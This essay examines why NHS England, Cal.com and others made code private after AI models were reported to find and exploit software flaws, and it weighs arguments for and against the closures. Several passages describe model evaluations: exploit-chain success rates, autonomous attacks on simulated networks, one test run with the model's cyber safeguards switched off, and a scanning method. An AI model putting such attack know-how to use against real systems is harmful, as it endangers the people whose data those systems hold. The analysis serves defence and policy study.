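# Secrecy as an institutional response to announced AI capabilities

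## What was announced and what institutions then hid

Defensive secrecy is the practice of publishing less about a computer system, or about a way of attacking one, to protect people from attack. It became an active policy question in 2026, when AI developers announced models that could find software flaws and work out how to exploit them with little human help. Some institutions responded by making public code private, and some AI developers withheld their findings or the models themselves from general release.

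Suppose a hospital runs an online service for booking appointments. Its programmers write the *source code*, which is instructions in a language that people can read. They keep it in a *repository*, an online store that holds the project's files and the history of every change. The hospital can make the repository public, so that anyone may read and copy the code, or keep it private. Before the service's phone app reaches patients, a program called a compiler turns the app's source code into a *binary*, which computers can run but people can read only with effort.

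Now suppose the service displays whatever booking matches the number in the web address, and the programmers forgot to check that the person asking is the patient who made it. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could use. Nobody is harmed until someone has an *exploit*, a working method of using the flaw, such as a short script that tries one booking number after another and saves each patient's details. The programmers remove the flaw with a *patch*, a line or two of code comparing the booking with the patient's login. The patch protects nobody until it is installed on the running service, and if ten other hospitals have copied the code, each has to install it too.

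### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another, in the video library FFmpeg, was 16 years old and had gone undetected even though automated tests had run the faulty line five million times.

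The figure of thousands was partly an extrapolation. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical account that Anthropic published the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that expert contractors had manually reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. If that rate held for the rest, the model would have found over a thousand critical flaws.

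The method was simple. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed at possible flaws, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report, with a demonstration exploit if it had found something. To spread the work, the researchers first had the model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw, then set separate copies to work on the most promising files. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. Because this procedure starts from source code, an institution with hundreds of public repositories would have reason to take notice. But Carlini and colleagues also described flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, which the model found after reconstructing plausible source code from the binary.

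Anthropic worried more about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave the model's ability to build complete attack chains as a primary reason for avoiding a general release. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

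Anthropic instead gave access to a selected group, under the name Project Glasswing, to give defenders a head start before models of similar ability became widely available. The launch partners were the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access to scan their own systems and open-source ones. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

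Developers benefit from describing their products as powerful, so outside checks matter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, mostly on tests of exploit development. The evidence for its ability to find vulnerabilities was weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used other AI scanners.

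### What the AI Security Institute measured

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its own results on 13 April 2026 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The evaluation included "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden string of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

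Such challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack requires many steps in sequence. The Institute had therefore built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", where a full attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill at attacking industrial equipment.

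The AI Security Institute cautioned that the simulated networks in these tests had no active defenders, lacked protective tools that real networks often have, and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. However, the model was still improving when it reached the Institute's limit on computing, so a longer run might have gone further.

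The Institute's results were a reason to expect more and better attacks against weak systems. But the Institute did not report comparing the same target with its source code public and private, so its results did not show how many of those attacks an institution would avoid by hiding its code.

### Where such capabilities stood by December 2026

The April figures were soon out of date. In May the Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5, from the rival developer OpenAI, solved The Last Ones in three of ten, which matched Mythos Preview's April score within weeks. In February the Institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both new models exceeded that trend.

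In July the Institute found, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that the best models anyone can download and run performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Restricting access to one company's model therefore gives defenders a limited amount of time, which has been getting shorter.

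On 1 December the Institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated network (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders planted no way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours and $168.

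These results also have limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public using the released version would not have the same tool. Even so, it had become much harder to doubt, as the Institute had in April, that models could successfully attack anything beyond weakly defended systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), telling all organisations that the progress of these models changes their risk calculations.

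Evidence of real-world harm lagged behind the test results. When the NCSC released its annual report in November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the maintainers of the Linux kernel had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Defenders may have been using their head start well, or attackers may not yet have caught up, and the November figures don't show which.

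### Three kinds of retreat

Institutions have retreated from openness in three ways: by closing code, by restricting data, and by holding back research or models.

Closing code means making a public repository private, in whole or in part. Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, moved its product to closed source in April 2026. In early May, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, reportedly issued an internal note called SDLC-8 that required staff to remove public access to code. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest post critical of the decision, gives a range of nearly 200 to over 850 affected repositories, depending on the source.

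Restricting data means withholding information about a system while its code may stay public. The booking service's programmers could publish the code that finds a free appointment and leave out the internal addresses of the servers, the location of the administrators' login page and the number of failed logins that triggers an alarm. Much of this was ordinary practice before Mythos Preview was announced. The UK government's guidance *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* (2026) lists such details as things that public repositories should already omit, and it bars passwords and keys from all repositories, including private ones.

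The institutions that withhold research or models are mostly developers. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, and OpenAI and Anthropic both withheld cryptographic findings in December 2026. Anthropic also withheld details of most of the software flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Over 99% of the flaws had no patch in April, and Carlini and colleagues described only a few of those that did. For a number of the others, they published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. Readers can later use the hash to confirm that the document existed in that form, but they cannot work out its contents from the hash. Carlini and colleagues promised to release each document after a patch, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. This is a form of *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the affected party before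 the public.

### Hiding a system and hiding a finding

An institution that hides its own system and a developer that hides a dangerous finding may both say they are protecting the public, but they need different arguments. If the hospital closes its repository, the running service still lacks the check, and an attacker can still find the flaw by changing the number in the web address. Only the hospital can write the patch. To justify closing the repository, it has to show that the extra time an attacker would need without the source code outweighs the loss of help from outsiders who might have found and reported the flaw.

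A developer that finds a flaw in someone else's operating system cannot patch the millions of machines at risk. If it publishes at once, attackers learn of a specific, usable weakness before the owners of those machines can do anything about it. Even the patch can help attackers, and Carlini and colleagues called it "a roadmap to the bug" for anyone who wants to attack machines that have not yet installed it. The developer's case for secrecy depends on how soon someone else would find the flaw and how long the repair will take. The secrecy usually ends once the patch is in place, whereas a closed repository can stay closed indefinitely unless someone sets a date to open it.

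According to the OpenSSF post, NHS England closed its repositories after receiving reports of vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing. Keeping those reports private until patches were ready is a much smaller step than closing hundreds of repositories, most of which the reports may not have concerned. An argument for keeping the reports private does not automatically justify closing the repositories.

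### What "reflexive" means

Critics often call closures of this kind reflexive. The word can easily become an insult, but in its neutral sense it means that the institution decides on a closure before anyone has stated what it would prevent. The UK guidance calls this pattern "blanket closure in response to uncertainty", and its remedy is a short *threat model* for any code that a department wants to close. *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* requires the threat model to state who the attacker is, what publication adds, and the realistic path to harm.

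A threat model for the booking service might start with a criminal group that wants to sell patients' records. The group could learn from the public code that the service never checks who owns a booking, a flaw it would otherwise have to find by trial and error. It could then copy the records before the programmers had a patch ready. Others can dispute each part of this model, and the last part suggests reopening the repository once the patch is ready. The claim that "AI has become good at hacking" may also be true, but it doesn't specify an attacker or a method of attack, and it applies equally to every repository in the country.

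On this definition, calling a closure reflexive describes how the institution reached its decision, not whether the decision was right. A closure may stop an attack or achieve nothing, whether it was reflexive or carefully reasoned. The definition is also hard to apply from outside, because an institution may have written a threat model and kept it private. The OpenSSF post objected that NHS England had published no threat model, but an outsider who sees only the closed repositories cannot tell whether one exists.

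## The case for closing first and assessing afterwards

NHS England told staff to make code repositories private while it worked out what the new AI models could do. Closing first and assessing afterwards can be a sensible policy, though critics call it reflexive. A hospital that suspects a batch of medicine is contaminated takes it off the shelf before testing it, because wasting a good batch does far less harm than poisoning a patient. Anyone defending the closures has to show that public code in the spring of 2026 was a similar case.

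### Guidance note SDLC-8

NHS England sent SDLC-8 to staff on 29 April 2026, three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, the health service's former digital unit, published the text in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026). The main rule was that all repositories "must be private by default". Staff could make a repository visible across the organisation if colleagues had a legitimate need for it. To keep one public, they had to show "an explicit and exceptional need" and get formal approval from the Engineering Board. Until then, anyone who wanted to keep code private had to justify it. Jones (2026), in *NHS to close-source hundreds of GitHub repos over AI, security concerns*, pointed out that the NHS service manual told teams to publish new code unless they had a good reason not to.

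The note justified the rule by citing the risk of "unintended disclosure" of source code, architectural decisions (how the parts of a system fit together), configuration detail (settings such as server addresses) and "contextual information", which might include a programmer's comment that an old component needs replacing. NHS England linked the risk to AI models, such as Mythos, capable of "large-scale code ingestion, inference, and reasoning". It called the rule a "red line" that would apply while it assessed the impact of such models.

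Teams that wanted an exemption had to email the engineering mailbox by the end of Wednesday 6 May, one week after the note went out. NHS England would make the other repositories private on Monday 11 May. The note did not define "P&P", its term for the public repositories affected, so the deadline may have covered only part of the organisation's code.

In public, NHS England described a milder step. A spokesperson told Digital Health News that it was "temporarily restricting access to some NHS England source code" and would still publish code where there was "a clear need" (*NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*, 2026). But according to Jones, NHS England did not estimate when the restriction would end or answer questions about which threats worried it most. The closest thing to an end condition was in a leaked message, which Eden attributed to a senior technical person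 at NHS England, that said the change would last "until we're on top of that risk".

Nobody has settled how many repositories NHS England closed. Eden put the number at nearly 200 in mid-May, in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, and warned that more might follow. OpenSSF's upper figure of over 850 dates from 17 May, when the closure was still partial. NHS bodies keep code under several GitHub accounts, so part of the gap may come from which accounts each count included. SDLC-8 referred to a central spreadsheet of public repositories, which would probably settle the number.

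### What prompted the note

The public record does not fully explain why NHS England acted when it did. Its spokesperson spoke only of assessing "rapid developments in AI models", and SDLC-8 named no flaw in any NHS system. On 6 May, HSJ (2026), a trade journal for health service managers, reported that it understood NHS England had issued the note after researchers with access to Mythos warned that the model could find and expose vulnerabilities in open-source software used across the health service.

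One of those researchers was Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, executive director of the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit that works to protect open-source technology. Harbuz told HSJ that the Lab had used its advance access to Mythos to find vulnerabilities and that he had alerted NHS England. If someone exploited them, he said, NHS services used by the public "could be seriously affected". But he did not support the closure, and said that restricting access to the code "will not improve security".

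Willison (2026), in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, stated as fact on 17 May that NHS England had closed its repositories in response to flaws reported through Project Glasswing, and OpenSSF did the same in September. Willison was commenting on Eden's post of the same title, in which Eden had only inferred that a report of Mythos's findings set off the decision. HSJ's reporting is therefore still the best evidence. A named researcher says that he reported flaws, and HSJ connects his warning to the note. NHS England's public statement neither confirmed nor denied the connection.

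Eden tried to find out by sending a freedom of information request, a legal demand for a public body's records. He was still waiting for a reply in mid-May, and by late November his original post listed several later developments but no reply. The records might also show whether the policy was already changing before Mythos, since NHS England had removed its open-source policy pages in December 2025, according to Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* (2025).

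The answer affects what closure could achieve and when it should end. HSJ described the flaws in one place as affecting "commonly used software" and in another as affecting open-source NHS software, and Harbuz said they were "not unique to the NHS". If a flaw was in code the NHS had written itself, like the missing check in the booking service, closing that one repository until the patch was ready might have slowed an attacker down. If the flaw was in a free login library that thousands of organisations use, the library would stay public whatever the NHS did, and closing the booking service's repository would hide only the fact that the service uses it. If no particular flaw lay behind the decision, NHS England was responding to a general worry about AI, and it is much harder to say what would have to happen before the code could reopen.

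### Cal.com's decision

Cal.com had made a similar decision two weeks earlier. Its co-founder and chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, explained it on 14 April 2026 in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*. He argued that AI had removed a protection that open-source companies used to take for granted. Breaking into an application once required a skilled hacker with plenty of time, and people lack the patience to check everything, but an AI model can scan a whole codebase systematically. Pumfleet wrote that being open source is now "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". His examples included the 27-year-old BSD flaw that Anthropic had announced a week before.

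Pumfleet also made a less familiar argument, which is better than the one about blueprints. Several start-ups were selling AI security scanners, and each scanner found different vulnerabilities, so Cal.com could not establish what was secure. If three scanners produce three different lists of flaws, a fourth will probably find something new. An attacker needs only one serious flaw that the company's scanners missed, so Cal.com could scan its code repeatedly, fix everything it found, and still not know whether the code was safe to leave public.

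The company made its production code, which runs its customers' service, private and released a separate version, Cal.diy, for hobbyists and developers under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. According to Pumfleet, the production code had diverged a good deal from Cal.diy, and the company had rewritten the core systems for authentication (checking who a user is) and data handling. If the rewritten parts were never public, an attacker who studies Cal.diy or an old copy learns less about the code that protects customers' data. NHS England, by contrast, was mostly closing code that anyone could already have copied.

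Pumfleet admitted that closure was "not a perfect solution" and hoped that Cal.com could return to open source one day, but gave no date or condition. A day later he wrote on LinkedIn that "Open source is dead", according to *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree*, an article in the free software publication FOSS Force. The article's writer thought that Cal.diy looked like a crippled product, but had not tried it.

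Pumfleet named the attacker's method (an AI scan of public code) and the harm (loss of customers' data), which is more of a threat model than SDLC-8 contained. But he described no attack on Cal.com and no particular flaw in its code. His threat model would fit almost any open-source company that holds customer data, and most of those companies did not close their code.

### Few others followed

Despite the publicity, few other governments or firms have been named as closing code for this reason. OpenSSF wrote that the NHS England pattern was "not a one-off", but supported this with a prediction that managers without technical training would keep closing code after briefings that covered AI's ability to attack and left out its value to defenders.

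Other British public bodies have removed repositories too. *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* (List, August 2026) describes an archive of deleted government code, including climate-related work from the Met Office Informatics Lab. List called it "flotsam and jetsam" and gave no sign that fear of AI was behind the deletions. Public bodies delete old projects for many reasons, so the archive is poor evidence of a wider retreat from open code.

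At least one department did the opposite. The housing ministry published the code of its in-house system for managing data from Homes for Ukraine, a scheme that places refugees with British hosts. Stevens (2026) announced this in September, five months after Mythos Preview, in *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source*. Stevens accepted that some code may need to stay private for security reasons.

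NHS England and Cal.com may have been right to close their code even though few others did. They may have had more to lose than most, since a health service, for example, holds unusually sensitive records. But most institutions kept their code open after the same announcement, so the announcement alone cannot explain the closures.

### The argument at its strongest

The argument starts with the advantage that source code gives an attacker. An attacker who has the booking service's source code can have an AI model search it, as Anthropic's researchers did, including parts of the service rarely reached by an outsider who can only send requests and read the responses.

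Good evidence that AI models can find flaws in government code came in November 2026. Chris Nesbitt-Smith, a researcher at the security company ControlPlane, used Anthropic's Claude Opus and Sonnet models to scan 349 public codebases from 33 British public bodies. *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) reports that he found problems in two-thirds of them. *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026), which appears to describe the same research, puts the number of serious flaws at more than 100. Opus and Sonnet are commercial models, so an attacker would not have needed access to Mythos.

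The worst case Kobie described involved the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England. It had left login credentials for a Microsoft system in a public repository for 18 months. ControlPlane confirmed with a single request that they still worked and that they opened all of the organisation's sites on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. An attacker could find the booking service's missing check by experimenting with web addresses, but could hardly guess a long secret key. For flaws like exposed credentials, a private repository therefore hides something that testing from outside would not reveal. However, an outsider found the key because the code was public, and closing the repository would not have cancelled the key, which had to be replaced.

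A model that can read all the NHS repositories at once makes their combined contents more dangerous than any single repository, which would be a reason to close the whole collection. The wording of SDLC-8 suggests this reply to the common objection that most NHS code is harmless. NHS insiders told Jones that very few of the repositories held anything remotely sensitive, and that many contained documentation or internal tools, such as web apps for managing clinic times. But one repository might name an internal server, another might show how two services prove their identity to each other, and an old comment in a third might reveal that a team never replaced an outdated component. A human attacker would have to read hundreds of repositories to put these facts together. NHS England published no example of such a combination, so the risk is plausible but undocumented.

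Repair is also slow, particularly in the public sector, where the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) described outdated and insecure systems as common. O'Shea (2026), in *Advice on Anthropic’s Mythos Preview cybersecurity model*, reported that in April a national cyber security centre told organisations to expect vulnerabilities to come to light faster because of Mythos, and warned that this could strain their patching, especially where they ran old systems with few options for repair. In October, organisations rushed to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Within about a week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA was urging federal agencies to patch because attackers had begun exploiting the flaws, according to Kelly (2026), in *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. This shows how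 little time a slow organisation has once attackers know about a flaw, although no government department could have prevented the attacks by closing its own repositories, since PHP is itself public.

Making a repository private takes minutes, while checking one properly may take days. Eden objected that assessing thousands of NHS repositories would be a massive job. A supporter of closure can argue that if the assessment takes months, assessing first would leave the dangerous repositories public all that time, because nobody yet knows which ones they are.

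### Reversibility and the value of waiting

The most important premise is that NHS England can reopen a repository it closed needlessly, with the same contents, but nobody can take back patients' records once criminals have copied them. A patient cannot change a psychiatric history the way they would change a stolen password. It therefore makes sense to risk a needless closure rather than a permanent loss of privacy, even if that loss is unlikely.

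A rough calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose that a breach would cost £50 million, and that keeping the code private costs £25,000 a week in administration and in work that others have to duplicate. These figures are invented. Let *h* be the extra chance of a breach each week because the code is public. Closure is then worthwhile in any week when

*h* × £50 million > £25,000,

that is, when *h* is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

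In April 2026 NHS England could not have known *h*. Suppose it thought there was a one-in-ten chance that *h* was 1%, and that *h* was otherwise zero. Its average estimate would be 0.1%, twice the threshold, so it should close the code even though it believes closure is probably pointless. If eight weeks of assessment then show that *h* is zero, it can reopen the code, having lost £200,000. If they show that *h* is 1%, it has avoided an expected loss of £500,000 a week.

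Waiting also gives an institution more information. Few outsiders had used Mythos Preview when NHS England issued SDLC-8, but the AI Security Institute published further tests within weeks. An institution that closed its code in April could decide in June with better evidence. It could also use the time for repairs. Muncaster's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (2026) reports that government departments had found more than 400 vulnerabilities in a series of AI hackathons by mid-June. In December the government said that an AI trial had found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments (iTnews, *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws in government systems*, 2026). These results show that an organisation could have used a few months' delay well, but they do not show that closure helped, because departments can search their own systems whether or not their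 code is public.

Saif Abed, founding partner of the cybersecurity consultancy The AbedGraham Group, defended NHS England on roughly these grounds. He told Digital Health News that closure was "a sensible temporary step" given how quickly AI was changing the threat. But he expected it to be followed by a published assessment of the threat that systems such as Mythos posed to the NHS, and a funded strategy for reducing the risk. Waiting produces no information that outsiders can check unless the assessment is published, and the flaws will still be there when the code reopens if the strategy isn't funded. In the invented example, an institution that closes its code and never completes the assessment pays £1.3 million a year whatever the true risk.

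### What the argument has to assume

Much depends on *h*, the chance of a breach with the code public minus the chance with it private. If outsiders' reports of flaws help defenders more than access to the code helps attackers, *h* is negative and closure makes a breach more likely. The UK government's guidance of 14 May took a much less favourable view of closure on this point and recommended keeping code open by default.

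The argument also assumes that attackers do not already have the code. Eden had helped get every NHS repository backed up before the deadline, and anyone else could have done the same. Such a copy would have matched the latest public version on the day NHS England closed the repository, and would become less useful only as programmers changed the code. A short closure of code that was already public hides very little from an attacker who has a copy, and a closure long enough to hide more is harder to call temporary. The argument works much better for unpublished code, to which SDLC-8 applied the same rule. An institution cannot undo publication, so delaying it by a few months does keep its options open.

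Closure must also do little harm while it lasts. Eden noted that tens of thousands of NHS web pages refer to the organisation's GitHub repositories, and other health organisations had built on the code. The disruption may be small over eight weeks, but it grows as people give up on the missing code and write their own.

Finally, a closure lasts until someone reverses it. A repository is easy to make public again, but SDLC-8 required a team to have an exceptional reason and a board's approval. A manager who reopens code and then suffers a breach will probably get the blame, while few people will notice a repository that stays closed for another month. In November, *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) found no sign that NHS England had reversed its policy after six months. SDLC-8 gave staff a date for closing their repositories and could also have set one for reviewing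 the decision.

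## The case for staying open by default

On 14 May 2026, the Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets technology standards across the UK government, advised public bodies to keep publishing their code. This was three days after the date NHS England had set for making its repositories private. Technology leaders in the civil service had raised concerns with GDS, according to The Stack's *UK gov tells public sector to keep publishing code*. The advice draws on the principle, much older than AI, that a system should be safe even when attackers know how it works.

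### Kerckhoffs's rule

The principle comes from military ciphers. In January 1883 Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system, meaning the tables, codebooks and machines, must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The key, a word or number that the correspondents agree on and can change, still had to be secret.

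His practical reason was that many officers need a copy of the codebook and any of them might lose it in battle, so an army should expect the enemy to get one even if nobody is disloyal. Replacing every copy is slow, but the correspondents can quickly agree on a new key. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English edition, Gantmann and Akhawe note that readers often forget this requirement that keys be replaceable. In *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) draws the wider lesson that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few of them and they should be easy to replace. The booking service's database password is a good secret by this standard, but its missing check is a bad one, because if that gets out the programmers have to repair the service rather than just change a password.

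Kerckhoffs's rule is that designers should assume the enemy knows how their system works. It does not require them to publish the design or imply that publishing is free of risk. A cipher that meets the rule is safe even when the enemy has the manual, but publishing the code of a booking service with a missing check could help an attacker. Someone who wants to close the repository can therefore accept the rule and reply that the service does not meet it.

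Kerckhoffs wanted openness. He urged the French army to adopt only an encryption method that it could teach openly in its military schools and that neighbouring countries were free to copy. He thought officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the mistakes that gave keys away. One of his examples was a coded dispatch that reached the war ministry on a Sunday, when the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try it without the key, and he broke it within hours.

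Kerckhoffs also answered an argument similar to the one for buying time. Some experts held that a cipher only needs to resist attack for three or four hours, because military orders soon go out of date. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read any other sent with the same key. Medical records stay sensitive for decades, so a closure that only delays an attacker does little for patients unless someone repairs the flaw during the delay.

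### Open design

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. "Open design" is one of eight principles the paper lists (reproduced in Levchenko's 2017 university course material, *Principles*). Saltzer and Schroeder gave three reasons for it: many reviewers can examine a protection mechanism without the review weakening it, sceptical users can check that the system is good enough for their purposes, and nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

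The first two reasons apply to both the booking service's phone app and the code on the hospital's servers. The last applies better to software like the app, which anyone can download and take apart. The hospital's code stays on its servers unless someone publishes it.

In a footnote, Saltzer and Schroeder conceded that the principle was "not universally accepted", especially among people used to military security. Those people agreed that a mechanism should not depend on the attacker's ignorance, but some would still have kept its design secret because this could make an attack much harder and, in particular, more likely to be detected. An attacker with the source code can look for flaws on a private computer, while one without it may have to send thousands of odd requests to the live service, where somebody might notice them. This is a good argument for secrecy as an extra layer, and it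 is consistent with Kerckhoffs's rule.

A defender of NHS England could cite another principle on the same page, "fail-safe defaults". Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying access unless someone has given permission, because in a large system people will fail to think properly about some of the objects. SDLC-8 applies the same rule to repositories, for much the same reason. But fail-safe defaults govern access to whatever a system protects, such as patients' records. Under open design, the safety of those records should not depend on hiding the code, so a repository does not need the same default.

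### The Government Digital Service's reasoning

GDS argued in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* that the danger comes mainly from weaknesses in running systems and slow repair. Publishing code does not create a weakness, and attackers can find many weaknesses without seeing the code, for example by probing the live service. A team's most important decisions are how it designs and configures its service, who can log in, and how soon it installs patches.

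GDS conceded that access to source code reduces an attacker's uncertainty and speeds up the search for flaws, that AI may increase this advantage, and that the advantage is greatest where maintenance is weak and fixes are slow. It asked leaders to judge whether the extra advantage was large enough to justify abandoning openness as the default. GDS thought the extra advantage was usually small compared with the effect of the weaknesses themselves.

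The evidence behind that view is thin. GDS attributed its main claim about risk to "user research" without describing the research or measuring how much source code helps an attacker. AI models have become much stronger since May, which makes GDS's concession about AI more important, though defenders can use stronger models too.

Its other arguments concern how closure affects an institution. One is that a private repository gives a false sense of security. If the hospital's managers believe nobody can see the missing check, they may put off the patch.

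Another argument is that closure can become "a one-way door". Programmers keep working on the code after a repository closes, and once they know that outsiders can't see it, they may paste in a server address or leave a candid comment about an old component. After a year, somebody has to check all of that before the repository can safely become public again. This weakens the case for closing first, which depends on NHS England being able to reopen a repository with the same contents. NHS England had still not reversed its policy in November, as we would expect if this argument is right, although it could simply have not finished its assessment.

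GDS also worried about precedent, because any department can copy a justification that mentions only "AI", and shared standards weaken as more departments do so. The fear was reasonable in May, but few other institutions are known to have followed NHS England since.

### What the campaigners added

Like some NHS insiders, Terence Eden argued that most NHS repositories held nothing an attacker could use. If he is right, closing them protects almost nothing, but outsiders also had few security flaws to find in them. The main loss is then that other organisations can no longer reuse the work. The security argument for openness applies to the minority of repositories that contain the code of live services.

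Eden pointed to the NHS Covid contact-tracing app. NHSX published its code, architecture and documentation as soon as the public could download the app. Millions of people installed it and hostile states had reason to study it, but according to Eden the published code caused no security incidents. This shows that publishing the code of a sensitive national service can be safe. But the app was a prominent project with a capable team, and it came out years before models like Mythos Preview, so it is weaker evidence about an old booking service that nobody has updated since its programmers left.

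The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that campaigns for software anyone may use, study, share and improve, objected to the closures a week before they were due. FSFE's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) argues that closure "only limits who can help find and fix problems". It also argues that because the public paid for the code, other public bodies should be able to inspect and adapt it, which also makes them less dependent on particular suppliers. This second argument would still count if closure made the NHS slightly safer, because it concerns public bodies' access to the code rather than the risk of attack. But FSFE overstated the security case when it called security through obscurity long "debunked" and said that private repositories do not protect NHS systems. Kerckhoffs's rule is a reason not to rely on obscurity, but it does not show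 that obscurity never slows attackers down.

In their guest post for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Sal Kimmich and Simon John argued that closing code in response to one restricted model has a "shelf life measured in a single release cycle", because models anyone can download trail the restricted ones by only a few months. Closing the code also does not remove its flaws.

This is a strong objection to closing code until the danger passes, because the danger is spreading to more attackers, but a weaker one to closing code for good. If anyone will soon be able to run a model that finds flaws in public code, an institution that can't repair its flaws has more reason to hide them. Kimmich and John would answer that it should use the same tools for repair, and they noted that authorities were recommending this. In June Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations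 to keep an inventory of the outside software they depend on and scan it for flaws, and in July the European Commission encouraged them to use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities faster.

### How other open-source firms answered Cal.com

Several companies with businesses like Cal.com's rejected its reasoning within days. Discourse (2026), whose forum software runs more than 22,000 online communities, agreed that AI had sped up the discovery of flaws and that defenders would not always find them first. But it argued that a web company can hide only part of its product, since much of the code runs in the user's browser. Closing the repository leaves attackers free to study the live service but means that only the company's own staff can read all the code. Discourse called this "a reduction in defensive capacity".

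Discourse said it was instead using an AI model to go through hundreds of controllers, the pieces of code that handle users' requests, and list possible flaws in each. For each possible flaw, an AI agent tries to write a test that demonstrates the problem on a working copy of the forum. Staff look only at the flaws the agent demonstrates, and they usually get a draft patch too. One monthly release fixed 50 security issues found this way. A full scan would cost about $2,000 at retail prices, or about $50 under a $200-a-month subscription.

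These results are good evidence for defending with AI but weak evidence for openness, because Discourse's own staff ran the scans and could have done the same with private code. Discourse has better evidence for openness in the security patches that hundreds of outside developers have contributed over 13 years. It also reported no sign in that time that public code had made it less secure, but it had no closed version to compare with, and nearly all of those years came before the models that worried Cal.com.

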